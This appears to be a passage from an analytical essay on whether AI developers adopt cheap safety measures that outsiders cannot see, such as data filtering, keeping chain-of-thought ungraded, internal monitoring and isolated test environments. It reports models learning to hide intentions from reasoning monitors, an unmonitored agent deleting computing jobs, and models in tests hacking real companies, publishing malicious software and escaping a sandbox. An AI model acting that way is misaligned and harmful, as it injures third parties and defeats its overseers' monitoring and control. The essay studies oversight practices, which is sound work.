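Withholding a product is visible only if the developer has already announced the product or chooses to talk about it, so a quiet delay is a costly measure that outsiders can't see. If OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date for its open model, outsiders would have taken the three extra weeks for ordinary development work.

Refused delays are just as hard to see from outside. If staff ask for another month of work on a model, managers refuse and nothing goes wrong, the public will probably learn of the request only through a leak or a resignation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff at one company recommend a delay 50 times, and that managers agree 10 times and announce four of the delays. Outsiders would see the same four cases of restraint if managers had agreed four times or 40 times.

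The known cases therefore show that developers sometimes accept a visible loss, but not how often they accept or refuse one. They are also weak evidence that visibility makes restraint more likely, because restraint that outsiders couldn't see is unlikely to have been recorded. OpenAI told David Robinson in reply that it holds models back when necessary. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check because OpenAI didn't name a model.

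## Low-cost measures that outsiders cannot see

Low-cost measures that outsiders cannot see help to separate the effects of cost and visibility. Wide adoption of these measures would suggest that developers respond mainly to cost, while low adoption would suggest that they respond mainly to visibility.

Four measures are low-cost and hidden from outsiders: removing dangerous material from training data, not rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks, monitoring the models that staff use, and checking that test environments are cut off from the internet. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from the developers themselves, mostly Anthropic and OpenAI, so a developer with no known lapses may have been careful or may not have disclosed them.

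### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which could help someone make a weapon. A developer can train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that with a little more training. If the developer removes the dangerous text before training, the model never learns what is in it.

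O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured the resources needed to filter training data. Their filter first searched every document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92% that contained too few to need further checking. A small classifier then checked the rest, using an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

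The share should be even smaller for a frontier model, because filtering costs depend on the amount of text, while training costs also rise with model size. For a model ten times larger than the paper's model, trained on the same text with the same filter, the share would fall to about 0.08%. A frontier developer might want a larger and more accurate classifier, but it could afford one.

The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous biology, over ten times as many as models with the best existing defences. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering doesn't replace other safeguards. The models were small, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

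At least two developers have reported filtering their data in this way. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI wrote in its model card for gpt-oss that it had filtered out hazardous biology material, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Other developers may do the same without announcing it.

The main drawback of filtering is probably lost ability, as with Kimi's hacking skills, not the computing power it uses. The stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set, and they accepted that some of these would be harmless. A developer that sells to biologists might hesitate to do that, so filtering has little downside only if the filter is precise or the customers don't need the subject.

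### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can monitor this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, because a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it will. In 2025 OpenAI warned that this method is fragile, because a model can learn to hide its bad intentions and still misbehave if training strongly penalises it for expressing them in its reasoning.

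Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To keep the reasoning honest, the developer should let the grader see the answer but not the reasoning. This takes hardly any computing power, but it is difficult because many teams build training tasks, and any of them can expose the reasoning to a grader by mistake.

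OpenAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they endorse the principle of avoiding such training. Anthropic also tries to avoid it, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted lapses.

| Developer and model | Share of training attempts affected |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (first error) | Less than 0.01%, near the end of training |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview (second error) | About 8% |
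| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | About 1.5% |

The figures in the first two rows come from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The third row's figure comes from a news summary on the trading platform Webull, which also gives Anthropic's goal of bringing the share below 0.1%. Claude Opus 4 had a similar problem earlier, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this kind of training.

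Redwood Research guessed that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it called this wild speculation. The larger error was probably easy to find. If 8% of attempts are faulty, someone who checks 100 at random has only about a 0.02% chance of finding none. The smaller error was much harder to find, since the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it.

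Anthropic's repairs took much longer than two weeks. The company traced the leaks to several misconfigurations, and in April 2026 it froze all changes to its main training tasks for about a month, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It rebuilt the underlying software, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various faults, and reinstated those tasks only after staff had fixed them. Much of this work was aimed at tasks that models could cheat on, so only part of the time and effort went to this measure. Still, the company accepted a month's disruption for work that customers would never see.

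OpenAI found its own errors by building a system to detect them automatically and running it on past training. It concluded that the effect on its models' reasoning was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the errors had caused. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models not to mention harmful goals. The scale of the training matters a great deal to this question, but OpenAI couldn't publish it because it is commercially sensitive.

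Like Anthropic, OpenAI had made this mistake, but even specialists who followed the subject closely couldn't tell from outside. Redwood's earlier article on Anthropic had praised OpenAI for seeming to avoid it.

### Monitoring models inside the company

Employees of AI companies give new models access to code and computing clusters, where a misbehaving model could delete work, leak information or interfere with research. The developer can have a second model monitor their actions and alert a person to anything suspicious, either immediately or in a later review.

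Monitoring can add very little to the cost of running a model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways to detect dangerous requests by reusing the main model's calculations, as Anthropic's public filters now do. A version of the main model with only its last layer retrained, which would add roughly 4% to the running cost, did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25%. A simple probe that would add perhaps 0.1% did about as well as a separate classifier that added 2%.

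A developer can also use two stages, as those filters do:

total cost = cost of first monitor + share passed on × cost of second monitor

If a probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the model and passes 5% of the traffic to a monitor as expensive as the model, the total is 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the model's cost. Some of the paper's cost figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The researchers also tested requests about biological weapons, and sabotage in a long programming session may be harder to recognise than such requests.

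The table shows what the Future of Life Institute had found by June 2026 from public documents and its survey.

| Developer | Monitoring of internal use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A monitor reads the full record of all standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and raises alerts |
| Anthropic | Promises to log all critical AI development work and have AI examine the logs |
| Google DeepMind | Will add safeguards, such as monitoring of reasoning, if it judges the risk of internal use unacceptable |
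| Meta | Promises regular assessments of the risk and summaries for the authorities |
| xAI | No public plan |
| Z.ai | No public plan, but told the Institute that it logs and analyses all internal use |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe systems that are already running. Anthropic (2025) listed automatic review of its staff's use of Claude Code among its safeguards, and OpenAI describes monitoring of its internal agents' reasoning as a practical safeguard. Google DeepMind's and Meta's entries are promises, and Meta's largely repeats what California law requires. Without its survey answer, Z.ai would look the same as xAI, which shows how misleading public documents can be.

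OpenAI's monitor is one of its most capable reasoning models, run at its highest reasoning setting, which must cost far more than a probe. Customers don't see the monitoring, but OpenAI has its own reasons to want it, since a misbehaving agent could damage the company's work.

Anthropic's monitoring had gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists one that the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic discovered the agents only because one deleted a large number of computing jobs. It believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm this. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact reviews to most other internal use of agents, but there is no public measure of how much its monitors miss.

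### Test environments that were connected to the internet

To find out how well a model can hack, testers often give it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The computers should be cut off from the internet so that the model can't attack anyone real. Someone can check this before the test starts by trying to connect to an outside address.

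In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had run with an open internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models broke into the systems of three organisations while taking tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

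In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed this incident in its first search of about 141,000 test runs, and found nothing else as serious when it widened the search to 481 million records.

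Anthropic at first thought that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September it decided that the models had also behaved badly, because they ignored evidence that their targets were real and took reckless risks to finish the task. But it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, and cites its earlier report of breaches at three labs that involved one vendor. If one vendor's setup was at fault, the incidents are not independent evidence of carelessness at each company, although none of those companies caught the fault beforehand.

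OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A simple connection test wouldn't have prevented the escape, because the environment appeared to be sealed.

### Neglect or ordinary error

The misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests was an ordinary error. Two organisations misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the computers were online. The lack of a check that would have caught the error is harder to excuse. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and, for most tests, had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The first incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had found three of the four incidents by the next day.

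The missing check would also have taken little effort compared with what followed. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks and had to search millions of records. It now requires outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is isolated, and to monitor the model while the test runs.

This was neglect in the everyday sense, but Anthropic more likely skipped the check because a test with only fictional targets seemed harmless than because nobody would see the check. Since early April the company had put a great deal of effort into other security work that outsiders couldn't see, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. Anthropic acknowledges that this work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. In the adoption model, Anthropic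 underestimated b, the benefit to itself of checking.

Low visibility may still explain why the errors lasted so long. Outsiders can spot a missing system card on release day, but they can't see that a grader is reading a model's reasoning or that a test computer is online. Even the two hacked organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions. In a similar lapse, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

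On this evidence, low cost seems to be enough for some developers to start a hidden measure, but not for them to carry it out reliably. The evidence comes mainly from two companies that are unusually open and have their own reasons to want most of these measures, so we can infer little from it about xAI or Meta. It also can't show that hidden measures fail more often than visible ones, because nobody knows how many errors the companies have never found or disclosed.

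An investigation by METR may provide better evidence. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records of the four incidents and other tests, and to let employees share confidential information with METR.
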